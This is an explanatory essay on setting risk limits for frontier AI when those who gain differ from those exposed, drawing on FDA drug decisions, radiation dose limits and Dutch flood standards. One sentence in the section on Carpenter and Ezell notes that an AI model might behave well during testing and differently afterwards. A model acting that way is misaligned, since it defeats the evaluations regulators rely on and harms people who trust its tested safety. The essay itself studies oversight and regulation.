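# When some people gain from AI and everyone bears the risk: how the split should affect the risk we tolerate

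## What does it mean for the people who gain and the people at risk to be different?

A risk tolerance is the highest probability of a given harm that a person, company or regulator will accept. Regulators apply such limits to medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and people who want a limit for artificial intelligence often start from one of these. For example, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on 6 May 2026 that the White House was studying an executive order under which AI models that might create security vulnerabilities would be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Law, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

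The comparison leaves out who takes the risk and who benefits. A patient accepts a drug's risks for their own benefit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its decisions on this, judging whether a product's benefits to its users outweigh its risks and allowing more risk where the potential benefit is great. An older FDA page describes a safe medical product as one whose risks are reasonable given the expected benefit and the alternatives. Hassett's remark came amid worry about cyberattacks on business and government networks. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker who used an AI model may never have bought anything from the company that made the model, so it may have no benefit to set against the damage.

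Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), published after President Trump signed an order with no mandatory approval, raises a different doubt about the drug comparison, this one about testing. A drug is one compound with a known formula, whereas a model behaves differently after fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or when someone connects it to other systems. Better tests would answer that objection, but bystanders would still bear risk without the benefit a patient hopes to get from a drug.

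Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the spring of 2026, one example was Anthropic's Mythos, which was among the models the White House had in mind. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. A borrowed tolerance is a risk tolerance taken from one hazard, such as nuclear power, and applied to another, such as AI.

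The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, reported that the most common proposals for the level at which a risk of death starts to matter were 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 were hard to find. Hansson added that people's acceptance of these levels does not make them acceptable. A bare figure also omits the conditions under which people came to accept it, so borrowing a threshold from another field is harder than the similar numbers suggest. A 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be well worth taking for a patient whom a treatment will probably cure, but intolerable to someone who merely lives downwind of the factory that makes the treatment.

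### Who bears the risk, who gains and who decides

In 2007 Hermansson and Hansson proposed a model that distinguishes three roles found in almost every decision about risk. The risk-exposed, or risk-bearers, are the people who would be harmed if things went wrong. Beneficiaries gain if the activity goes ahead and succeeds. Decision-makers decide whether and how it goes ahead. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) point out in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* that one person can hold two or all three of these roles.

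Hermansson and Hansson consider the people at risk, the people who benefit and the decision-makers in pairs, and ask seven questions about how they relate. To what extent do the people at risk benefit from the risk? Are the risks and benefits fairly distributed? Could redistribution or compensation make the distribution less unfair? To what extent do the people at risk decide on the risk themselves? Do they have the relevant information? Are any of them, such as future generations, impossible to inform or consult? Does the decision-maker benefit from a risk that other people run?

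*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns the same roles into a three-step procedure. First, the analyst identifies the people concerned and assigns the roles. Second, the analyst refines this classification and looks for ethically troubling combinations. Third, the analyst considers whether each person's benefit outweighs that person's risk, how risks and benefits are spread across the group, whose rights the activity affects, and who holds power over it. Hansson meant the procedure to supplement, not replace, the usual analysis of probabilities and severities.

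In *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025) single out two troubling arrangements, one in which people decide and benefit without a matching share of the risk, and one in which people bear the risk and have no other role. They applied this analysis to rollups, services that bundle cryptocurrency transactions to make them cheaper. In 86 percent of the 129 projects they examined, the operators could change the software before users had time to withdraw their money. Users could lose their funds, and the operators collect fees whether or not that happens.

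The table below fills in the roles for four people.

| Person | Risk | Gain | Say in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer patient on an approved drug | Side effects, some of them fatal | A chance of a longer life | Whether to take the drug, on a doctor's advice |
| Neighbour of a chemical plant | Illness from emissions, death in an accident | Little, unless the neighbour works there | Close to none, short of objecting or moving away |
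| Airline passenger | Death in a crash | The journey | Whether to fly, but not how the airline maintains the aircraft |
| Person who never uses AI | Whatever harm AI does to the public, up to extinction | Uncertain and indirect | A vote, at most |

The passenger's position is similar to the patient's. Someone who lives under the flight path faces a small risk from the same aircraft but doesn't travel on it. That person is a third party, meaning someone who faces a risk from a product but neither makes nor uses it. The plant's neighbour is usually a third party too, and so is the person who never uses AI.

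That last row is the hardest to fill in, though there is some evidence about risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. Its 272 experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to the risks of AI. They rated two groups as most vulnerable, users of AI and affected people who do not necessarily use it, such as employees about whom an AI system makes decisions. This suggests that avoiding AI gives a person little protection. They rated the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as least vulnerable.

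It is harder to say who gains from AI than who bears the risk. Someone who has never used a chatbot may one day take a medicine that an AI model helped to find, or may lose a job to AI. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes how developers should justify an AI system ethically. It has them identify beneficiaries and risk-bearing groups separately, and quotes Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". The warning needs some care when applied to catastrophic risk from AI, since the catastrophe and the medicine are both forecasts. But it does rule out counting a hoped-for medicine as though the person at risk already had it.

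### Mismatch, choice and the size of the gain

Mismatch is the degree to which the people who bear an activity's risks do not benefit from it, or gain little compared with what they could lose. It is a matter of degree because people can gain something and still get a very poor bargain. Ishmaev and colleagues describe a user who saves a little on a single cheap transaction but takes on a small chance of a large loss. They argue that this user, though formally a beneficiary, is in substance closer to the people who only bear risk. Similarly, two households equally far from a chemical plant face the same risk, but the mismatch is smaller for a household that earns its whole income there than for one that only gets a slightly better bus service from the plant's taxes.

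A mismatch between who gains and who bears a risk is different from a lack of choice about the risk, although the two often occur together and are easy to confuse. When a town adds fluoride to its drinking water, residents get fewer cavities and run a small risk, chiefly of marks on the enamel of children's teeth. Hardly any of them chose this individually, but most of them benefit, so the risk is involuntary while the mismatch is small. For a resident with full dentures, who has no teeth left to protect, the mismatch is nearly complete, although the water and the lack of choice are the same. A healthy volunteer in the first human trial of a drug chooses the risk but has no disease for the drug to treat. The volunteer gives written consent and may leave at any time, and any medical gain goes to future patients. An unpaid volunteer is the clearest example, because a fee would also be a gain.

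Hermansson and Hansson list separate questions about whether the people at risk benefit and whether they decide. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, Hansson likewise treats the distinction between taking a risk voluntarily and having it imposed as one morally relevant property of an action, and the distribution of the risk and its benefits as another. Voluntariness is also a matter of degree. Hansson (1987) illustrated this with a scale that runs from contaminants in one brand of cigarettes, which a smoker can avoid by switching brands, through the harmful substances in all tobacco smoke, to air pollution.

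Lack of choice and the mismatch between who gains and who bears the risk need different remedies. To fix the lack of choice, a regulator has to give people a say or a way out. Paying them a share of the profits would reduce the mismatch but still leave them without a say. Someone who never uses AI can complain both that nobody asked them and that they gain nothing, and an argument that answers one complaint may not answer the other.

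Mismatch also differs from the size of the total benefit. Hansson's example is a polluting factory in Sweden. Its economic advantages to the Swedish population exceed the total health risk, so it passes a standard risk-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and risks. But the neighbours bear all the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the money. Suppose the factory brings in 100 million kronor a year and does 10 million in damage. The balance is 90 million whether the neighbours own the factory, which makes the mismatch slight, or shareholders in another country do, which makes it severe.

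Nuclear safety rules have the same gap. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that sets nuclear safety principles, requires that activities with radiation risks yield an "overall benefit". Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would rewrite the principle so that the benefit, in money or in kind, must reach the people at risk near the facility.

The debate about approving AI models also focuses mostly on totals. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that any safety evaluation must count the benefits lost through delay, including lives saved by faster diagnosis, earlier access to drugs and productivity gains. These benefits could be very large, and a regulator would be wrong to ignore them. But their total doesn't show how much each person at risk would gain. Each might gain a lot, since nearly everyone falls ill at some point and would be glad of a faster diagnosis.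 Some might also gain much less than others, and only an account of who receives what can settle that.

### When everyone faces the same event

The factory's shareholders can avoid its risks by living in another country, but nobody can avoid human extinction that way. If an AI system caused it, the head of the company that built the system would die along with a farmer who had never heard of the company. For this one hazard, then, the inequality lies mainly in the gains, because everyone is equally exposed.

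Smaller catastrophes fall in between. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that providers of computing infrastructure are largely insulated from many AI risks, with exceptions including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities and environmental harm. This is a judgement about whole categories of risk, not a measurement, but it fits the expectation that a strong market position gives less protection as the harm grows.

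Developers who would die in an AI catastrophe have a strong reason to prevent it, but that may not make them as cautious as everyone else. A person who expects wealth, influence or a place in history from success may accept a chance of disaster that a person who expects a slightly cheaper phone bill would refuse, even if both value their lives equally. Hansson remarks that risking your own life to earn a fortune is morally different from risking someone else's. A developer who runs a risk of extinction is risking other people's lives as well as their own.

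Under this criterion, the less the people at risk stand to gain from an activity, the lower the probability of harm regulators should tolerate, other things being equal.

There is a serious objection to the criterion, though many people find it obvious. A death is as bad for the person who dies whoever profits from the activity, and money that a regulator makes a company spend on protecting one group might save more lives elsewhere. Anyone who defends the criterion has to explain why it should matter at all who profits.

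Neither the seven questions nor the three-step procedure produces a number, so a regulator could accept both and still not know whether to halve a limit or divide it by a hundred. The right adjustment depends partly on where the limit comes from. A limit for drugs is based on patients who benefit, so it may have to be much stricter for people who gain nothing. A limit for people who live near a nuclear plant may already account for their small share of the benefit, and tightening it again for that reason would count the mismatch twice. The adjustment also depends on how large AI's benefits are and how widely they are shared. If nearly everyone at risk stands to gain a lot, the mismatch is slight and the criterion will hardly change the limit.

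## How does drug approval weigh side effects, and what changes when other people are exposed?

American drug law sets no maximum probability of death that we could borrow for AI. Instead, the FDA weighs a drug's health benefits to the patient against its risks to that same patient. It has done so since 1938, when Congress required new drugs to be safe but did not define the word. George Larrick, the FDA's commissioner at the time, told a congressional hearing in the 1960s that under the dictionary definition of safety the agency would have had to take nitroglycerin off the market, according to the FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner*, a 2005 ruling about an antibiotic for poultry.

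### Weighing a drug for the people who take it

The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes how reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its risks. They fill in a table with four rows, and for each row they write down the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons.

In the first row, reviewers describe the condition, including who would take the drug, how the disease progresses, and how it affects patients' daily lives and survival. The second row covers current treatments, including how well they work, what harm they do, and which patients they don't help. Together, these rows largely determine how much risk the new drug may carry, even though neither describes the drug itself. The FDA may accept more risk when patients have no other therapy. It expects to accept less when safer treatments exist, or when the drug is preventive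 and the people taking it may be healthy.

The third row covers how large the benefit was in trials, how long it lasted, and whether the trials measured something patients care about. Reviewers also check whether a few patients gained a great deal even though the average benefit was modest. The fourth row, on risk and risk management, covers how severe, frequent and reversible the side effects are, how confident reviewers are that the drug caused them, and what could reduce them. The options range from a warning on the label to a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a programme the manufacturer must run, which can include compulsory training for prescribers or limits on dispensing.

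The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe one completed table in *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017). The table was for pimavanserin, a drug for the hallucinations and delusions that can come with Parkinson's disease. Reviewers put the unmet need for a treatment in the first row and the other drugs doctors were already using in the second. They put the main trial result in the benefit row, the serious side effects in the risk row, and plans for monitoring after approval under risk management.

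Reviewers combine the rows by judgment, not by a formula. They decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the whole group of patients who would take the drug, and an individual patient might decide differently. The FDA may refuse a drug that some patients would gladly take, for example if most patients would gain little and nobody can predict who would gain more.

The patients a drug harms are often not the ones it helps, and someone who dies of a side effect may have gained nothing from the treatment. The risk is defensible because, before treatment, that patient also had a chance of benefiting. This defence is weaker if a test can show beforehand that one group will get most of the harm and another most of the benefit. The FDA can then limit approval to the second group.

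### A fatal infection and a rarer harm to infants

Natalizumab (Tysabri) shows how large a risk this procedure can allow. It treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the insulation around nerves and which can gradually leave people unable to walk. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, suspended sales because trial participants had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a viral brain infection that often kills and leaves many survivors severely disabled. There were three confirmed cases, two of them fatal.

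Two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2006 estimated natalizumab's benefit and risk. Polman and colleagues randomly assigned 942 patients to the drug or a placebo. After two years, disability had worsened in a sustained way in 17 percent of those on the drug and 29 percent of those on the placebo. The drug also cut the relapse rate in the first year by 68 percent. Yousry and colleagues reviewed more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and put the risk of PML at about 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment.

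Out of 1,000 patients, around 120 would avoid a lasting loss of function over two years, and about one would get PML. The PML estimate was uncertain because it rested on only three cases. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, and nobody knew the risk with longer use.

Patients told an FDA advisory committee that month that they understood the danger and wanted the drug back, because they expected the disease to disable them without it. The committee voted unanimously for the drug's return, and the FDA agreed in June 2006. Doctors, infusion centres and patients had to enrol in a monitoring programme, and the label generally reserved the drug for people who had tried other treatments without success or could not tolerate them.

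Patients who travel to a hearing to ask for a drug are probably keener on it than those who stay at home, but surveys can reach both groups. Johnson and colleagues (2009), writing in the *Journal of Neurology*, asked 651 people with multiple sclerosis to choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary treatments that differed in effectiveness and in the risk of a serious side effect. The researchers used these choices to calculate the highest risk that patients would accept for a given benefit. On average, patients would accept a 0.38 percent yearly risk of death or disability from PML to cut their relapses from four to one and delay progression by five years instead of three.

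The trial estimate works out to roughly 0.07 percent a year, so these patients would have accepted more than five times the risk natalizumab seemed to carry. The comparison is rough, because the hypothetical treatment's benefits didn't match the trial's, and choosing on a questionnaire is easier than agreeing to an infusion. Still, it suggests the patients at the hearing were not unusually reckless. The FDA now invites companies to submit such evidence, but it does not base approval on patients' willingness alone.

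Later research separated patients by risk. Bloomgren and colleagues reported in 2012 that the risk of PML was at most about 0.09 per 1,000 for people without antibodies to the virus that causes it, and about 11 per 1,000 for people who had the antibodies, had taken immunosuppressants and had been on natalizumab for more than two years. A single figure for the risk patients accepted in 2006 therefore combined people for whom the drug was well worth the risk with others for whom that was much more doubtful.

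The outcome was different for RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. The FDA licensed it in 1998, and its maker withdrew it in October 1999 after reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. Later estimates put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants, a tenth of the PML estimate. Doctors can usually treat intussusception if they catch it early, whereas PML had no good treatment.

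The vaccine was withdrawn over a rarer and milder harm largely because each American infant stood to gain so little from it. Rotavirus killed a few dozen of the roughly four million children born each year in the United States, where hospitals could treat the dehydration it caused. In poorer countries it killed hundreds of thousands a year. The same vaccine, with the same risk, might have saved far more children there than it harmed, as critics of the withdrawal argued at the time.

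The contrast between these two decisions fits the FDA's stated policy of accepting less risk for healthy people, but we can't tell how much of it is due to the difference in benefit. Infants cannot consent, and health officials may also have feared that a scare would put parents off other vaccines. In both cases the person at risk was also the person meant to benefit, so the decisions support only the half of the criterion about people who gain little compared with what they could lose. They don't show what regulators do when the gain goes to someone else.

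### Counting people who never took the drug

Some drugs reach people they were not prescribed for. In 2009 the FDA learned that children had suffered serious side effects after touching the skin of adults who used testosterone gel. The agency required a prominent warning and a risk programme with clearer instructions for users. According to the National Academies, this was the first such programme designed only to protect a third party. Men could continue using the gel, but they became responsible for keeping it away from children.

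The risks of opioid painkillers are harder to confine to the patient. The patient may become addicted, but a teenager may also find the tablets in a bathroom cabinet, or someone may sell them. The National Academies committee noted that the FDA had generally reviewed opioids in the same way as other drugs, and argued that the agency should also count effects on households, communities and people who take the drug without a prescription. The committee's proposed version of the FDA's table added rows for families, society, diversion to illegal markets, and effects on the use of other drugs, including illegal ones.

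The committee suggested doing this in three steps: identify every relevant outcome, measure each as well as the data allow, and combine them in one framework, ideally with a common unit such as years of healthy life. Clinical trials would supply only some of the data, since they follow patients under supervision and provide little information about the people patients live with. The committee proposed asking household members about harms during trials, and monitoring sources such as online forums and treatment centres.

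The FDA adopted much of this approach in its draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019). It said it would consider misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose "for both patients and others", and named children, teenagers and visitors in the patient's home. It would compare these risks with those of painkillers already on sale. The guidance was still a draft in October 2023. By then the FDA had commissioned an outside assessment, Brillient's *External Review of FDA Regulation of Opioid Analgesics* (2023), in which five experts found clear progress on the National Academies' recommendations but more work to do.

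The FDA had already acted on such risks with Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone. Its maker, Endo, reformulated the tablet in 2012 to make it harder to crush and snort. Some people who misused it began injecting it instead, and shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C, most notably in Scott County, Indiana. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to remove the drug from the market. This was the first time the agency had tried to take an opioid off the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed to withdraw the drug, but maintained that its benefits outweighed its risks for suitable patients who used it as intended.

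Opana ER is only partly a case of harm to third parties, because the people who injected it were using the product, though not as patients, and most of them had chosen to. Someone who caught HIV from a partner without ever touching the drug is a clearer example. The case still shows that a good result for patients who follow the label is not always enough to keep a drug on sale. It also closely matches the FDA guidance for tablets meant to deter abuse, which lists a shift from snorting to injecting, and the infections that follow from shared equipment, among the things to check.

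A regulator can count harm to other people without giving it more weight than harm to patients. Suppose a painkiller gives patients benefits worth 100 units but does 40 units of harm to them and 50 to other people. A regulator who considers only patients finds a net benefit of 60 units. One who counts everyone equally finds a net benefit of 10 and still approves the drug. Only a regulator who gives extra weight to harm to people who don't benefit would refuse it. With a weight of 1.5, the harm to others counts as 75 units, and the drug does a net harm of 15.

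Opioid policy mostly follows the second approach. The National Academies committee wrote that approving an opioid expected to cause 500 overdose deaths a year might be excellent policy if it prevented 5,000 from other opioids. The 500 need not be among the people who would otherwise have died, and the example gives their deaths no extra weight. The committee looked beyond totals in one respect, warning that the best policy for the whole country could create unacceptable problems in states or regions already vulnerable because of, for instance, established trafficking routes or unemployment.

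### Enrofloxacin: when the producer's gain does not count

Bayer sold the antibiotic enrofloxacin for chickens and turkeys under the name Baytril. The people at risk were those who might catch resistant bacteria from poultry. According to the FDA's *Withdrawal of Enrofloxacin for Poultry*, the agency's veterinary centre argued that the drug caused resistant *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, to develop in the birds. It also argued that the bacteria passed to people and that the resulting infections were a health hazard. Doctors treated people with a closely related antibiotic, ciprofloxacin.

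In October 2000, the veterinary centre proposed withdrawing the drug's approval. Bayer asked for a hearing and argued that the FDA had to weigh the drug's benefits. Without it, Bayer said, producers would lose more birds, and raising replacements would use more water and create more waste. Bayer also claimed that the drug benefited human health, because birds in healthier flocks would be more uniform in size, so processing machines would spill less faecal matter on the meat and fewer people would fall ill.

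In the final decision of July 2005, the FDA commissioner ruled that none of these benefits could count. Under the law on drugs for food animals, the FDA may weigh a drug's benefits to the animal against its risks to the animal. But the meat must pass a separate test of safety for people, which requires a "reasonable certainty of no harm" regardless of the benefits. The judge at the hearing had excluded the economic and environmental evidence but would have allowed evidence of benefits to human health. The commissioner excluded that as well.

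The commissioner relied mostly on what Congress had intended. The drafters of a 1958 law on food additives had considered and rejected weighing benefits, and Congress extended that law's no-harm test to animal drugs in 1968. But the commissioner added that weighing benefits would be unreasonable even if the law were unclear. For human medicines, the commissioner wrote, "the risks and benefits run to the patient", and a doctor weighs them for that patient. Enrofloxacin's approved health benefits, however, were for birds, and Congress had given the agency no guidance on how to weigh one group's benefits against another group's risks.

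The burden of proof also favoured the people at risk. The veterinary centre only had to raise serious questions about the drug's safety. Bayer then had to show that the drug was safe, and the commissioner found that Bayer had not done so.

This reading of the law was open to dispute. A federal appeals court had ruled in a 1974 case about a livestock growth hormone that the FDA must weigh a drug's benefits, and the same court considered itself bound by that ruling in 1980. The FDA commissioner concluded that two later Supreme Court decisions, about workplace safety and air pollution, had in effect overruled the 1974 ruling. Halpern (2009), in *Antibiotic Treatment of Food Animals*, notes that earlier FDA decisions had considered benefits to animal health, the environment and the economy.

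AVMA's *FDA stops use of enrofloxacin for bacterial infections in poultry* (2005) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association objected to the result, concerned that birds would suffer because the alternatives were few and less effective. Farmers had been giving the drug to fewer than 1 percent of chickens, when serious disease threatened a flock. The commissioner treated animal welfare as irrelevant to human safety. Bayer might have lost even under a test that weighed benefits against risks, because the commissioner also found its economic testimony too unreliable to consider.

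Antibiotics for people also breed resistant bacteria, which can spread to someone who never took the drug. Yet the FDA responded in 2003 by changing the labels. According to the National Academies, the new wording told doctors to prescribe antibiotics only when they strongly suspected a bacterial infection. Ciprofloxacin remained available to patients, while the related veterinary drug lost its approval for poultry. Both uses created the same type of risk to outsiders, but ciprofloxacin treated sick people and the veterinary drug gave producers healthier flocks. We can't tell from this comparison whether the FDA cared more about who benefited or about the kind of benefit.

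The no-harm test began as a rule for food additives, which are used by the people who eat them, so Congress did not write it specifically for bystanders. In the 1950s, food companies opposed any review of benefits, arguing that buyers and sellers should judge an additive's value. A strict test can thus protect people who gain something from a product. It matters to people who gain nothing because no amount of profit for others can justify an exception.

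### What carries over to frontier AI

Approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs would require more than choosing between these tests. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that this works for medicines because of conditions that frontier AI may not meet. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and regulators know which companies make drugs and can see the trials. Regulators also know most of what to look for, such as liver damage, and trials usually produce enough cases to count.

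Natalizumab only just met that last condition, with three cases among some 3,000 people. Regulators have no cases to study for a catastrophe that has never happened. Carpenter and Ezell add that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. An AI model, unlike a molecule, might also behave well during a test and differently afterwards.

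Carpenter and Ezell's point about risks that spread matters most for people outside the market. A drug that fails its trials goes unused and harms hardly anyone. An AI model can be dangerous while it is still in development, because someone could steal it or build a similar one, so outsiders may face a risk before any approval decision. A company could also move to a country with weaker rules. A bad medicine sold abroad mostly harms patients there, but Carpenter and Ezell expect harms from AI to cross borders easily, so they consider common international rules far more important for AI than for medicines.

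A drug trial also recruits from the people who would take the drug, so its volunteers can represent future patients but not those patients' neighbours. The National Academies could suggest asking members of an opioid patient's household what had happened to them, but there is no comparable group to follow for an AI model whose misuse might harm anyone.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and better tests or a small number of large developers could make approval more workable. They also warn against adopting the strictest possible rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. But they see a problem with learning as we go, because the worst outcomes may be hard to escape. These objections, like Just Security's doubt about testing, would apply even if everyone at risk stood to gain.

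Regulators who wanted to apply drug law to AI would have to choose between two precedents. For patients, a drug may carry a serious or even fatal risk if the same people can expect a large enough benefit. For bystanders, under the standard set by the enrofloxacin decision, the manufacturer must show a reasonable certainty of no harm, and its own gains don't count. A person who uses an AI model to understand a diagnosis is somewhat like a patient. A person who never uses AI, but whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted attack, is closer to a bystander who caught a resistant infection from chicken.

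The bystander precedent excludes benefits to the people at risk as well as benefits to producers. This mattered little in Bayer's case, because the FDA commissioner thought the claimed benefit to human health was too remote to consider anyway. With AI, it could mean ignoring a cure that reached the people the rule protects. Someone who sees humanity as a patient deciding on risky surgery would therefore choose the first precedent, and would need to show that the expected benefits reach the people at risk.

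## Which safety rules already set limits by who benefits?

Drug law treats patients and bystanders differently but sets no numerical limit on the risk to either. Radiation protection does set numerical limits. Nearly all national radiation rules are based on recommendations from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. The 2007 recommendations sort people partly by whether they benefit.

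The ICRP measures exposure in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights a radiation dose by the harm it can do to the body. Natural sources give most people two or three mSv a year. People who set safety standards commonly assume that each extra mSv raises a person's chance of eventually dying of cancer by about 1 in 20,000.

### Patients, workers and neighbours of a nuclear plant

Under ICRP's system, any new use of radiation must do more good than harm overall. Governments look for a benefit to society as a whole, "and thus not necessarily to each individual", so Hansson's polluting factory could pass this test.

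Whoever runs the source must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking costs into account. This rule can still leave a few people with high doses. For example, a plant might have money for only one improvement. A better filter would spare each of 10,000 townspeople 0.01 mSv a year, and a wall would spare each member of one family of four 5 mSv a year. The filter would cut the combined dose by 100 mSv and the wall by only 20, so a manager who looks only at the total would buy the filter and leave the family with far more radiation than anyone else. To prevent this, ICRP introduced the dose constraint in 1990, which is a cap, used in planning, on the dose any one person may get from one source. ICRP's stated reason was that benefits and harms are "unlikely to be distributed through society in the same way", and it repeated this in 2007.

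ICRP recommends no dose constraint or dose limit for patients, because the same person receives the benefit and the harm, and a cap might make the diagnosis or treatment less effective. Radiotherapists give a tumour a dose that would kill the patient if it reached the whole body. For scans, hospitals compare their usual doses with a benchmark based on what other hospitals give, and investigate if theirs are unusually high.

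For everyone else, ICRP offers three bands that regulators use to choose a constraint. For emergencies and existing sources, such as radon gas in houses, they choose a reference level instead.

| Dose | Situation of the people exposed | Protection they should get | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv or less | "Little or no individual benefit", though society benefits | General information, and periodic checks on how radiation could reach them | Members of the public near a plant in normal operation |
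| Over 1 and up to 20 mSv | They usually benefit from the situation, though not necessarily from the radiation | Information where possible; in planned work, training and individual dose assessment | Workers, carers of patients who have had radioactive drugs, people with radon at home |
| Over 20 and up to 100 mSv | Nobody can control the source, or reducing the dose would be disproportionately disruptive | Information about the risk, individual dose assessment, growing efforts to reduce doses near 100 mSv | People caught in a radiation emergency |

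The doses are measured per year or, in a short emergency, as a total. Above 100 mSv, ICRP accepts only exposures that are unavoidable or that serve to save life or prevent a serious disaster. It holds that no other benefit, to the individual or to society, could make up for so much radiation.

Separate dose limits apply to a person's total radiation dose from all regulated sources in planned situations. Workers may receive an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. Members of the public may receive 1 mSv a year. In special circumstances, they may receive more in a single year if their five-year average does not exceed 1 mSv a year.

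The worker's limit for the whole body is therefore twenty times the public's. In the 2007 limits, the worker's was ten times the public's for the skin (500 mSv against 50) and the lens of the eye (150 against 15). In 2011, after evidence that cataracts form at lower doses than it had thought, ICRP cut the worker's eye limit to an average of 20 mSv a year but left the public's at 15. If ICRP allowed extra risk in fixed proportion to benefit, it should have lowered the public's eye limit as well.

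Radiation limits for carers depend more plainly on who benefits. Someone who looks after a patient at home after treatment with a radioactive drug may receive about 5 mSv over the whole period after one treatment. A casual visitor comes under the public limit of 1 mSv a year. *Information for healthcare providers*, part of ICRP's online guide ICRPaedia, explains that carers are allowed more because they benefit directly. It adds that higher doses may be appropriate for the parents of a very sick child, or for an elderly person who wants to look after a sick spouse.

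### The Dutch policy factor

Dutch engineers have turned benefit into part of a multiplier. The method concerns individual risk, the yearly probability that one particular person is killed by an activity. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an online engineering textbook, a government advisory committee on flood defences developed it from accident statistics. The rule is:

individual risk < β × 10⁻⁴ per year

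The policy factor β loosens or tightens the limit according to how voluntary the activity is and how much the person at risk benefits. At β = 1, the limit is an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000, roughly a young man's risk of dying in traffic.

| β | Individual risk per year | Example | Voluntariness | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | Mountain climbing | Voluntary | Direct benefit |
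| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Riding a motorcycle | Voluntary | Direct benefit |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Driving a car | Neutral | Direct benefit |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Flooding | Involuntary | Some benefit |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Factory or LPG filling station | Involuntary | No benefit |

Flooding gets 0.1 because people in the Dutch lowlands did not choose the danger but do gain something from living in a prosperous delta. To find out how strong the dikes must be, an engineer divides the permitted individual risk by the probability that a flood, once it happens, kills a given person in the area. TU Delft uses 0.1 for that probability, a cautious estimate. The permitted chance of a flood is then

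(0.1 × 10⁻⁴) ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ per year,

or 1 in 10,000. With the factory's β of 0.01, the same dikes could fail only once in 100,000 years on average. The Dutch government itself proposed an individual limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for flooding in 2014, and new flood standards took effect in 2017.

Individual risk leaves out how many people are exposed. TU Delft's example is a car with a technical fault that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone each year. If 1,000 Dutch people drive one, a death is rare. If ten million do, the fault kills about 100 people a year, though each car is as safe as before. The committee therefore proposed a second rule for societal risk, the probability of accidents that kill many people at once, considered across a population:

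E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

N is the number of people an activity kills nationwide in a year, and E(N) is its expected value, or long-run average. The standard deviation σ(N) measures how much individual years vary around that average. The number k sets how heavily to penalise this variation, and the committee proposed 3. The factor β is the same as before, so for flooding the total must not exceed 10.

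The standard deviation makes a large difference for rare disasters. Suppose one installation has a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that kills one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 100. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. But σ(N) is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second, so with k = 3 the left-hand side is 0.31 for the first and 3.01 for the second. The installation that could kill 100 people therefore uses about ten times as much of the national allowance.

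A national total doesn't tell a dike engineer what to build, so the next step is to divide it among places. Suppose there are A independent places, and in each an accident that would kill n people has a small yearly probability p. The standard deviation for one place is about n√p. Variances add up across independent places, which makes the national figure n√(Ap). For rare accidents the expected toll is so small beside this that we can drop it, leaving k × n√(Ap) ≤ 100β. Solving for p gives

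p ≤ (100β ÷ k√A)² ÷ n².

The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, areas that dikes and high ground protect from flooding. With β = 0.1 and k = 3, the permitted probability is 0.11 ÷ n². A flood that would kill ten people is therefore allowed about once in 900 years, and one that would kill 1,000 about once in nine million. For floods that would kill fewer than about 33 people, the individual limit of 1 in 10,000 is stricter. TU Delft adds a third calculation, which balances the cost of higher dikes against the damage they prevent, and the strictest of the three results applies.

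The societal rule's formula for each place squares β, so cutting β to a tenth lowers the permitted probability of an accident a hundredfold under that rule, compared with tenfold under the individual rule. Whether the people at risk are judged to gain "some benefit" or "no benefit" therefore matters much more when the accident could kill many of them.

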